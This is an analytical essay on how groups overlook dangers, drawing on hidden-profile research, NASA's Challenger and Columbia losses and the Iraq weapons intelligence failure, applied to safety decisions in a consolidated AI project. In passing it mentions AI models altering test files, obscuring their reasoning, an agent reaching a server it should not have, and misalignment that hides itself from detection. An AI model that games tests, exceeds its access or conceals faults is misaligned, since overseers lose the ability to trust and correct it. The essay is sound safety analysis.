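Each judge starts out preferring B. Discussion often fails to correct this because facts that all the judges know are more likely to come up than facts only one knows. Suppose each judge has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all three then comes up 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³), and a fact known to one comes up 30 percent of the time. On average the judges hear about two of A's three weaknesses and 1.8 of A's six strengths, so someone who fairly counted everything said would still choose B.

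Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 studies of hidden-profile tasks in 2012. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision on these tasks than when everyone had all the information. Larger groups talked for longer but spent a greater proportion of the discussion on what everyone already knew, because a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each of eight judges has a 30 percent chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to all of them comes up 94 percent of the time, while a fact known to only one comes up 30 percent of the time. *How to improve group decision making* (Jarrett, 2009) describes an earlier meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups, which also found that groups spend most of their time on shared information.

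*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes three people who each know the same two incriminating facts about a suspect and a different exonerating fact, so each would convict even though the full evidence favours acquittal. A decision to release a model can easily take the same form. Suppose everyone in an AI project has seen good test scores and positive feedback from trial users. One team has also found altered test files, another has noticed that the model's written reasoning has become vaguer, and a third knows that an agent reached a server it should not have. Each team then has two reassurances and one worry, and nobody knows about all three worries. The message board that one OpenAI team saw in May is an example of such a worry.

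Consolidation could help. Competing companies create a hidden profile across the industry because each keeps its own worrying facts to itself, whereas one organisation could put everything in a shared database. But pooling the facts is not always enough. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates, then the record of a discussion that contained all the information. Even without the usual failures of group discussion, people hardly ever solved the hidden profile. They tended to judge the new facts by the preference they already had, and a shared database would not correct this failure of acceptance.

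### Real dissent and assigned dissent

Groups do better when some members disagree before the meeting starts. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a choice among four job candidates. When all three members began with the same wrong favourite, they hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began divided did better, even when no member had initially favoured the right candidate. A dissenter can help even when wrong, because arguing leads people to share facts they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

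An organisation with too little real disagreement can appoint a devil's advocate, as Janis recommended. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy produced better decisions than relying on an expert's plan alone. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate also made better decisions than groups in free discussion. However, the groups with an advocate had more personal conflict, which could make a good decision harder to carry out, and the benefit may shrink when the decisive facts are more deeply hidden.

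In experiments in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth found that a sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than someone assigned to dissent. Colleagues of an appointed critic know that the critic may not believe the objections, and the critic has no reason to keep raising them after the meeting. An AI project that assigns one team to argue against every release should expect some benefit, but less than from a team whose members believe the model is unsafe.

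Accountability is an easier remedy, but it may not suit this case. In experiments by Marceline Kroon and colleagues (1991), groups whose members expected to be held accountable for the decision found it harder to agree and took fewer risks, especially if members were accountable individually. Kroon's team expected accountability to help groups that are anxiously avoiding a painful choice, but not groups carried away by the prospect of a great success. People who believe they are about to build the most valuable technology in history are probably in the second situation.

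At present, a researcher who thinks a laboratory is being reckless can move to another one or start one, as the former OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic did. This produces sincere dissent that the first laboratory can't suppress, but it also leaves that laboratory with fewer people who disagree. With only one project, critics who wanted to keep working on frontier AI would have to remain. Some would argue, and others would keep quiet to protect a job they couldn't find elsewhere.

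### What consolidation would change

Most of Janis's conditions for groupthink already exist in the competing laboratories, so merging them would not create those conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a co-founder as chief executive, a mission that encourages staff to think well of their own motives, and close rivals that keep everyone under strain.

| Condition | Support from research | In competing laboratories today | Likely effect of consolidation |
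|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Weak | Often high | Could fall, at least at first |
| Insulation | Some, mostly from historical cases | Limited by rivals and outside evaluators | Rises unless outsiders have real access |
| Directive leadership | Good for narrower discussion, poor for worse decisions | Common | One leader's preference would reach everyone |
| No methodical procedure | Some | Varies by company | Depends on the project's rules |
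| Similar members | Some, from historical cases | High | More mixed after a merger, then probably less |
| Stress | Weak and mixed | High | Could fall, unless a foreign rival remains |

Consolidation would most directly worsen the condition Janis called insulation, in which a group doesn't hear the judgment of qualified outsiders. A company with rivals hears some of that judgment whether it wants to or not. A single project would lose its rivals' judgment, and outside evaluators could replace only part of it, because they would have no frontier model of their own to compare with the project's. But a monopoly that gave independent experts full access and had to answer them in public might be less insulated than a secretive start-up with rivals.

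Several strong founders with different opinions do less damage than one, because a method that one of them dismisses can survive at another's company. In a single project, the director's early preference could close off a line of research everywhere at once. Janis's advice that leaders start out impartial would matter more there than it does now, but someone able to win control of such a project may not be the sort to follow it.

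Methodical procedure can help a group avoid groupthink. Christopher Neck and Gregory Moorhead (1992) studied the jurors who tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking. Most of Janis's conditions for groupthink were present, including insulation, which courts impose on purpose. The researchers found none of the symptoms and mostly credited the jury's methodical way of working. Like a single dominant project, a jury has no rival. But jurors decide one case and then disband, whereas the staff of an AI project would be judging models they had spent years building.

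Defenders of consolidation can also reply that a large merged project would be less cohesive than the companies it replaced. People from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would bring different methods and old grudges, and would disagree before they met to discuss a decision, which helped in Schulz-Hardt's experiment. This is a fair point about the first few years, but the finding that cohesion hardly predicts groupthink weakens it. The useful differences would also fade as the project trained its own recruits and settled on one way of doing things.

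The risk of groupthink may also depend less on the size of the organisation than on the small group that makes its decisions. Bertram Raven's study of the Watergate cover-up found that the dozen or so men around President Nixon did not much like one another and were held together by loyalty to him. Janis replied that a core of five made the decisions, and that they were close enough for groupthink. Esser reports the dispute without settling it, but on either account the many thousands of other people who worked for the government made no difference, because they took no part in the decisions. A merged AI project could have a large and argumentative staff, and its release decisions might still rest with a handful of people who owed their positions to the director.

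## How did NASA come to accept the flaws that destroyed two shuttles?

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, groupthink was the leading explanation for the decision to launch until the sociologist Diane Vaughan published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. Vaughan thought the trouble had begun years before the final pre-launch meeting, as NASA's engineers and managers slowly changed their idea of what was normal. She called this the normalization of deviance. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in much the same way.

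NASA is a useful comparison for a single dominant AI project because for three decades it ran the only American spacecraft that carried people. It had a Soviet rival for part of that time, but nobody else flew the shuttle or had the data to judge it.

### How the standard moved

In Vaughan's account, the cycle starts when engineers find something the design did not allow for. They flag it as a possible danger, study it and conclude that it is acceptable within some limit. The shuttle then flies and returns safely, which seems to confirm the analysis. When a slightly worse anomaly turns up, the engineers compare it with the last one they accepted instead of with the original design. Each step looks small, so nobody has to decide to tolerate a large danger. Vaughan told Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that NASA's staff "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

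NASA also treated the shuttle as a routine vehicle, though it was experimental. *System Effects* explains that many of its parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so one more anomaly didn't stand out. Few people saw the whole pattern. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way layers of administration kept information apart without anyone needing to hide it.

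### The O-rings, 1977 to 1985

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each shuttle. Morton Thiokol built them in steel segments, and two rubber O-rings, one a backup, sealed each joint. Hot gas was never supposed to touch the rings.

The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, known as the Rogers Commission, traced the problem to a 1977 test. Thiokol had predicted that pressure would close the joint, but in the test it bent the joint open. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". His branch chief sent memos of protest in 1978 and 1979, and the Commission found no reply to either. Ray also consulted an O-ring manufacturer, whose staff thought NASA was asking the ring to do more than it was meant to. NASA engineers and an outside expert had therefore noticed the error at least two years before the first shuttle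 flew in April 1981.

The flights then supplied more evidence, and NASA found reasons to accept it.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | How NASA dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First erosion of a primary ring, 0.053 inches deep | Did not raise it at the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and noted that a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a test |
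| January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Soot beyond the primary rings and heat damage to a backup ring | Called the risk acceptable because exposure was brief and there was a backup |
| April 1985 | A primary ring that had eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and erosion of its backup | Blamed the leak test, raised its pressure and kept flying |

The reasoning in early 1985 relied on the backup ring. Yet in December 1982 NASA had formally reclassified the joint because the backup might not work once the joint bent, and three months later officials waived the rule requiring a backup. Several managers continued to believe the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

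NASA's leak test probably made the damage worse. Technicians tested the seals by forcing air into the joint, which could blow holes in the protective putty. The holes then focused hot gas on the O-ring. As NASA raised the test pressure, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12 percent to 56 percent and then to 88 percent. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol understood the connection, but they wanted to be sure the rings had passed the test.

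Warnings also lost detail as they moved up through NASA. An 18-page briefing in February 1985 included a warning that cold made leaks more likely. NASA's top-level review later received just one chart on the subject, with nothing about temperature. In July, after the April damage was discovered, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a formal constraint on launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row, and the senior officials who ran the shuttle program did not know it existed.

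In July 1985, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failed joint could kill a crew. In October, his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" A task force was slowly working on a new design. In December, although the joint still hadn't been fixed, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system. Brian Russell, who had written the internal request, told the Commission that he did it because he was asked to.

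### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning was below freezing. Thiokol's engineers recommended in a teleconference that NASA not launch if the O-rings were colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. According to the Rogers Commission, George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy challenged the engineers' reading of the data.

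Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launching, and Thiokol came back on the line with that recommendation. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

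Lund later told the Commission that Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Boisjoly had too little data on cold joints to prove it.

But the participants had better data than they realised. They looked only at flights with damaged rings and saw no temperature pattern, since rings had been damaged at both 53°F and 75°F. By the Commission's count, all four flights with joints at 63°F or below had suffered heat damage, against three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about 0.3 percent of the time. The count applies to the joints between booster segments, the kind that failed on Challenger. The nozzle joints had often suffered damage in warm weather too, which made the pattern harder to see.

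Thiokol also had a physical explanation. In bench tests in 1985, its engineers had squeezed an O-ring and then moved the metal away, as happens when a joint opens. At 100°F the rubber kept touching the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F.

Of the four steps, noticing worked best. Reporting failed between Marshall and the officials above it, who testified that they had not heard about Thiokol's objections. Acceptance failed repeatedly over more than eight years, so the fix came too late.

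An independent rival might not have noticed much more. Ebeling told the Commission that the whole solid-rocket industry had the same casual attitude to O-rings and that information passed between competitors, so several booster companies could evidently share one mistaken assumption. A second way of reaching orbit would have helped more. The Commission found that the country's dependence on the shuttle had put NASA under relentless pressure to fly more often.

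### Did the managers knowingly take the risk?

Many people take a simpler view of Challenger, that managers knew the danger and launched anyway. The Rogers Commission came close to this view, concluding that Thiokol's management had reversed its position to please a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission believed that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

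Vaughan tested that story against the documents and rejected it. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she found that the people involved were following the norms of their workplace, and that nobody broke the rules or knowingly gambled with lives.

The testimony mostly supports her on the years before 1986. In August 1985, program managers told NASA headquarters that it was safe to fly, but they also laid out the history of ring damage, which they would probably not have done if they were hiding a gamble. Even Boisjoly testified that the test data had made him comfortable with flying under normal conditions. Michael Weeks, the headquarters official who signed the 1983 waiver, recalled that people in the program considered the boosters among the least worrying parts.

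Vaughan's claim that no rules were broken is too strong, though. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the Commission found that it had not. The night before the launch, Thiokol's managers also heard a clear warning from the people who knew the joint best. Drift explains why NASA was willing to fly with damaged rings, but pressure from its customer was probably a large part of why Thiokol changed its mind in half an hour.

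Vaughan's account suggests that conscientious people would do much the same as NASA's managers did, so hiring better managers might not protect a single AI project.

### How little a safe flight proves

The physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster, and reported their answers in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report. Working engineers put the risk at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

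Estimates of the main engines' risk of failure varied almost as widely. NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, and Marshall's engineers at 1 in 300. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The loss of Columbia was the second disaster in 113 shuttle missions, a rate of about 1 in 57.

Managers took the shuttle's record of safe returns as evidence that it was safe to fly. But if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, NASA still had a 79 percent chance of completing its first 24 flights safely (0.99²⁴). If the risk was 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 100 percent. Two dozen safe flights therefore did little to show which estimate was right. Feynman compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

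Feynman also objected to how officials used the term "safety factor". Hot gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only if it lost a full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that a new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam has no safety factor. The beam was not supposed to crack, so the design has already failed.

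Feynman found the same drift in the main engines, where turbine blades were cracking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counted a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA was free to drop that stricter standard and came to count only a blade that had broken completely. By that definition no engine had ever failed, and NASA treated the cracks as a maintenance problem. Feynman allowed that this might be justified, but NASA did not know whether cracks would always grow slowly enough for a blade to last the flight.

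### Columbia

Seventeen years later, the flaw was in the insulating foam on the shuttle's external fuel tank. The design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle, whose heat-resistant tiles were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the tank had shed foam on at least 65 of the 79 missions for which there were photographs.

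After each safe landing, technicians repaired the tiles. In 1983 a 19-by-12-inch piece of foam came off a ramp on the tank. NASA closed the matter once technicians had repaired the tiles, and there is no record that it corrected the cause. NASA came to treat foam as a "turnaround" issue, meaning work between flights. In December 1988 debris left more than 700 marks on the shuttle Atlantis and knocked off a tile. The mission's commander later told the Board that hot gas might have burned through if a thick aluminium plate had not happened to lie under the missing tile.

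In October 2002, a foot-long chunk of foam broke off the same ramp during an Atlantis flight and dented the insulation on a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying this as a formal anomaly, which would have required the program to resolve it before the next launch. Managers ordered a study instead and let its deadline slip until after two more flights. They justified the first of those flights partly by saying that foam had never caused dangerous damage.

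NASA's safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that foam would not come off the same area again. The office left out three earlier foam losses that NASA knew about and did not account for the many flights without usable pictures. The Board found seven foam losses in 72 flights with good images, a rate of about 10 percent. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss in the next two flights was 19 percent (1 − 0.9²), compared with 2 percent under the safety office's estimate. As with the O-rings, a poor choice of which flights to count made the danger look smaller.

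The schedule gave managers a reason not to look too closely. NASA had promised to deliver Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by February 2004. A long delay would have made that date impossible to meet and kept the station's crew in orbit beyond their 180-day limit. These pressures appeared to the Board to have influenced the decision to keep flying.

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. The next morning, analysts reviewing the launch film saw debris hit the shuttle, according to Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage from orbit, but managers declined to request them or to have the crew inspect the shuttle. They did not believe foam debris could do serious harm. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

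Managers had also assumed that they could do nothing about serious damage even if they found it, though the Board thought a repair or rescue might have been possible. People who believe they can't fix a problem have much less reason to look for it. An AI project could likewise neglect to look for misalignment if it had no plan for handling a badly misaligned model.

A rival would have had no shuttle of its own to compare with NASA's. NASA needed someone outside the program who could refuse to let the shuttle fly. The safety office did not play that role, and its estimate made the program's case for flying look stronger than it was.

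### Why the reforms did not last

The Rogers Commission had tried to create such a check by recommending a safety office that answered to the head of NASA and had direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but didn't give it full authority, and each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director.

After the Cold War ended, NASA lost its best argument for a larger budget, and the shuttle program's purchasing power fell by 40 percent in a decade. The agency cut staff and handed some safety oversight to contractors. It also tied the shuttle's schedule to the space station's. The Columbia Board concluded that by 2003 the inadequate concern about anomalies, the silent safety program and the schedule pressure had all returned.

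The Board therefore recommended that an independent technical authority, somewhat like the one behind the US Navy's submarine safety program, control the shuttle's technical requirements and every waiver of them. Under that arrangement, a manager in Mulloy's position could not have waived a constraint he had imposed himself. Warwick reported in Flight International that the Board had no confidence that vigilance after an accident would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

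A critique of NASA's preparations to resume shuttle flights, published by SpaceRef, described how requirements became "goals" once they proved difficult to meet. It warned that a "best-effort" standard let the agency appear to have met a commitment when it had not.

Some of these weaknesses reappeared after the shuttle retired. In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station on its first crewed flight, and several thrusters failed as it approached. NASA sent the capsule home empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule nine months after launch (Michigan Public, 2026). In February 2026 NASA classified the flight in a 311-page report as its most serious category of mishap, alongside Challenger and Columbia. The investigators blamed NASA's leadership and culture as well as the hardware, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident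 a type A mishap* (2026). They also found weaknesses in how NASA oversaw Boeing (Wattles, *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’*).

Starliner is the one NASA case with a real competitor, and competition had mixed effects. NASA had hired two companies so that it would not depend on either, and SpaceX's capsule gave it a safe way to bring the crew home. But Particle.news' *NASA Releases Starliner Test Findings, Declares Type A Mishap* reported that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the wish to keep two providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions. That wish gave NASA a motive to be lenient with the weaker provider.

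### The same cycle in AI companies

AI companies have standards that they could loosen in the same way. Anthropic and others have defined thresholds for dangerous abilities in advance and promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. It is unclear whether they will keep to those definitions when a real model gets close.

Anthropic reworded some of its thresholds in its August 2026 Risk Report. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the threshold for new biological weapons now depends only on whether a model can replace scarce human experts. He thought that was a reasonable main scenario but worried about leaving out the others. He now expects any leading company whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it.

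His remedy is suited to the cycle Vaughan describes, though he doesn't mention her. He wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to exclude it. He accepts that a company must sometimes be able to relax its rules, since otherwise it would never dare to write strict ones. He also expects companies to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it stays below the official threshold, whereas NASA failed to act on the danger from the foam.

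A changed threshold is therefore only weak evidence of drift, because the company may have learned something that justifies the change. Thiokol had test data showing that a damaged ring could still seal, but it did not understand why the damage varied so much from flight to flight. An AI company would be in a similar position if it raised a limit because nothing had gone wrong yet, without knowing why its model misbehaved.

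Uneventful use is only a partial substitute for that knowledge. Some severe misalignment might go undetected because it appears only in particular circumstances. Anthropic argued in its report that the expected harm from such misalignment was low, but Thezvi thought the argument rested mostly on the company's experience so far. That experience is much larger than 24 flights, and it is good evidence against faults that show up in everyday use. It reveals much less about how a model would behave with new powers or less supervision, just as launches at 53°F and above could not show how a joint would behave at 31°F.

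Companies can also overlook a problem by defining it too narrowly. Anthropic's main analysis of misalignment covered deliberate harm by a model and excluded honest mistakes. Thezvi objected that most of what went wrong at OpenAI that summer was incidental damage by models pursuing other goals. He also doubted that a dangerous fault would look very different from the minor misbehaviour that companies already detect and tolerate. NASA had that difficulty with the foam, since the fatal strike looked like many harmless ones.

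AI projects differ from the shuttle program in two large ways. First, Anthropic's initial assessment of its own hacking incidents was too lenient, but the company reran its model under altered conditions and corrected the assessment within weeks. NASA could not refly Challenger's earlier missions at lower temperatures. Second, NASA had soot, eroded rubber and broken tiles to examine after almost every flight, while a model with a self-concealing error might leave no comparable evidence. An AI project could therefore go wrong as NASA did, but with far less warning.

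The cycle can also occur under competition. Boeing had a powerful competitor when it built the 737 MAX, and today's AI companies have several. A rival's stricter rules give outsiders a basis for comparison, but they may not be binding, just as the FAA's stricter rule about cracked blades did not bind NASA. A single dominant project would have no rival whose rules could be compared with its own, so much would depend on whether anyone outside the project could veto its waivers.

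## Why did US intelligence misjudge Iraq's weapons, and did the reforms work?

Only NASA flew the shuttle, so few outsiders could correct its mistakes. By contrast, several American intelligence agencies, each with its own staff and leaders, assessed Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war, and most of them made the same errors. They were also judging the hidden intentions of a government that had deceived them before, which is closer to the problem of judging an AI model than anything NASA faced.

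### What the agencies concluded

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment. According to its declassified *Key Judgments* (2002), Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for these weapons and for weapons programs.

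| Claim in the estimate | Main evidence | What the Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program | Purchases of aluminium tubes | The program ended in 1991, and the tubes were for rockets |
| Iraq had biological weapons and mobile factories to make them | One informant | Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992, and there was no sign of mobile factories |
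| Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical weapons | Gaps in Iraq's records and satellite pictures of trucks | No substantial stockpile |
| Iraq had missiles that exceeded United Nations range limits | Missile tests and deployments | Correct |

US intelligence agencies wrote the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programs in about three weeks, although an estimate on such a subject would normally take several months. Senator Richard Durbin had requested the estimate on 9 September 2002, during the debate over going to war. The agencies had never before produced an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons programs, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's July 2004 report.

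A presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman published a second inquiry in March 2005. The commission explained in *Case Study: Iraq* (2005) that the agencies held one long meeting to settle their differences, and that a committee of nuclear specialists had tried but failed to meet about the tubes in the weeks before it. The drafters didn't think more time would have changed their conclusions. They were probably right, since most of the assumptions behind the estimate were years old.

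### How a suspicion became a certainty

After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies learned that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than they had thought. Iraq then obstructed United Nations inspectors for years, and inspections ended in 1998. The commission considered it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had banned weapons. Over time, though, analysts came to treat the suspicion as fact and to require proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable informant could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program.

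Analysts took evidence against their suspicion as a sign of deception, so it could hardly change their minds. When satellite pictures showed a wall across the path that mobile weapons trailers were supposed to use, analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool them. When Iraq explained that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The commission concluded that analysts had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved".

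The analysts were right that if Iraq was good at hiding weapons, a satellite picture with no weapons in it was weak evidence that there were none. But some analysts wrongly treated such a picture as evidence that Iraq did have weapons.

Analysts also built new judgments on old ones without passing on the doubts, which both inquiries called "layering". In the chemical weapons estimate, for example, analysts saw a certain type of truck in pictures of ammunition depots and inferred that Iraq was moving chemical weapons, and then that it had recently made more. A review after the war concluded that the pictures probably showed ordinary maintenance and supply work. To use invented numbers, if each of three inferences has a 70 percent chance of being right when the one before it is right, the final conclusion has only a 34 percent chance (0.7³), and a reader who sees only that conclusion cannot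 know this.

Some of the apparent increase in Iraqi activity may have come from increased surveillance. The agencies more than doubled their satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and analysts who did not know how much coverage had grown mistook the additional sightings for an increase in activity. An AI developer that expanded its monitoring and then saw more alerts could make the same mistake.

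### One informant behind several judgments

The claims about biological weapons relied mostly on an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He was talking to a foreign intelligence service, which refused to let the Americans question him but passed his statements to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. The DIA circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

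Nobody took full responsibility for checking him. The DIA unit that handled his reports thought its job was to pass them on, and it left the checking to analysts. His story was technically plausible and fitted what the analysts already knew, but those were the only things they could check.

There were plenty of warnings about Curveball. An American official who met him in May 2000 found him hung over and speaking excellent English, although the foreign service had told the Americans that he spoke none. By early 2001 the service was calling him "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was still inclined to believe much of his account.

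Three other informants seemed to confirm his story, with one report each. The DIA had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts were using it again by July. Another recanted after the war.

Curveball also influenced judgments on subjects he had not reported on. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq didn't have much of a chemical weapons program. Curveball's reports pushed them the other way, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Both judgments therefore depended partly on Curveball's fabrications, even though they seemed to support each other.

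In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claims about mobile factories to the United Nations Security Council. He had tried to remove doubtful material from the speech, but nobody told him about the doubts about Curveball. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reporting in May 2004, months after travel records had shown that he was not in Iraq when he claimed to have been at a weapons facility. Two analysts had to leave the CIA's weapons analysis centre: one who had argued that Curveball was a fabricator, and another who had pressed for a reassessment of the chemical program.

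### The tubes and the dissenters

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed the tubes were for centrifuges that would enrich uranium for bombs. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for artillery rockets.

Experts at the Department of Energy agreed that Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges, but thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick to work well. Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made from them to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000, more than any country secretly pursuing a bomb had ever run.

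The tubes also had exactly the same dimensions and material as those Iraq had used in rockets in 1996. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which was meant to be expert in conventional weapons, nevertheless judged them very unlikely to be for rockets. Its rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rockets, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. The center's opinion made the CIA more confident in its own view. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges.

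The Energy Department and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) both dissented in the estimate on the tubes. INR also argued that the evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a full nuclear weapons program. Air Force intelligence dissented on Iraq's small drones, which it thought were mainly for reconnaissance rather than delivering chemical or biological agents.

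The estimate recorded these objections, but the procedure gave agencies the same weight whether or not they had relevant expertise. One senior intelligence official complained that the FBI had the same vote as Energy. The summary mentioned Energy's dissent on the tubes, but the commission warned that wording such as "most agencies believe" may obscure a dissenting agency's greater expertise.

The dissenters were only partly right. Energy still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, citing weaker evidence, including supposed uranium purchases from Niger. An Energy analyst later admitted that the department had not wanted to deny the rebuilding just before a war. INR thought Iraq was making at least a limited effort to obtain nuclear weapons capabilities.

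### Why several agencies made the same mistake

After September 11, critics faulted the intelligence agencies for not sharing information. On Iraq, analysts knew what their colleagues in other agencies thought, and most agreed. They had read many of the same reports, remembered underestimating Iraq's weapons programs before the 1991 Gulf War, and assumed Iraq was still hiding weapons. Another agency with that background would probably have agreed with the majority.

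The useful dissents came from offices with expertise the others lacked. Energy had nuclear engineers, and the Air Force knew about drones. INR's analysts stayed on one subject for longer than most, and on the tubes they deferred to Energy's experts. But a second opinion helps only if the people giving it have examined the question carefully. The Ground Intelligence Center was also a separate office with its own specialists, and its mistake made the CIA's worse.

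Foreign intelligence services were not very independent either. They shared information without always revealing who had supplied it, so several services could unknowingly rely on the same informant and seem to confirm one another. The commission described this as international groupthink. The British and Australian services were, on balance, more cautious than most US agencies about the aluminum tubes.

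The best independent check came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectors, who returned to Iraq in late 2002 and concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. When they examined documents describing Iraq's supposed uranium deal with Niger, they immediately recognised them as forgeries. One document dated a meeting Wednesday, 7 July 2000, but that day was a Friday. An Italian journalist had given the papers to the US embassy in Rome in October 2002, but the CIA did not properly examine them for months.

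Before the war began, people had therefore noticed the error about the tubes, and some had doubted Curveball. Reporting failed when the doubts about Curveball did not reach Powell. The most damaging failure came at the next step, acceptance, when the CIA heard the objections about the tubes and explained them away. An independent rival with its own access to Iraq would have helped, as the IAEA did, but only if the people in charge had been willing to listen.

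### Was political pressure to blame?

Neither inquiry found evidence that officials had forced analysts to change their conclusions. Every analyst the commission questioned denied it, and the CIA official who investigated complaints of politicisation found none either. The commission did acknowledge that some analysts sensed that challenging the accepted view would be unwelcome. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) went further, judging in an excerpt from its study that pressure "appears to have been unusually intense".

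Paul Pillar, one of the intelligence officers responsible for the estimate, published a harsher account in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006. He argued that the Bush administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made, and that asking analysts whether anyone had pressured them would reveal only the crudest attempts. In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), Joshua Rovner argued more broadly that leaders are likely to politicise intelligence when they have publicly committed to a policy that faces serious opposition at home, and that this happened over Iraq.

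Pillar is right that denials are weak evidence, because people can adjust to what their leaders want without noticing. But pressure for war cannot explain the whole error. The agencies began to grow more alarmed about biological weapons in 2000, before George W. Bush took office. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also thought Iraq possessed banned weapons.

Politics may do more to explain why the agencies sounded so certain. In May 2002 the White House asked for a public paper on Iraq's weapons. When officials later tried to make that paper and the estimate's summary consistent, they removed phrases such as "we assess" from the summary.

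Ordinary management also discouraged dissent. In an April 2004 survey, 17 percent of analysts in the CIA's weapons centre reported that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, compared with 23 percent across the whole analytical directorate. A single AI project could have this problem even if no politician took an interest in its work.

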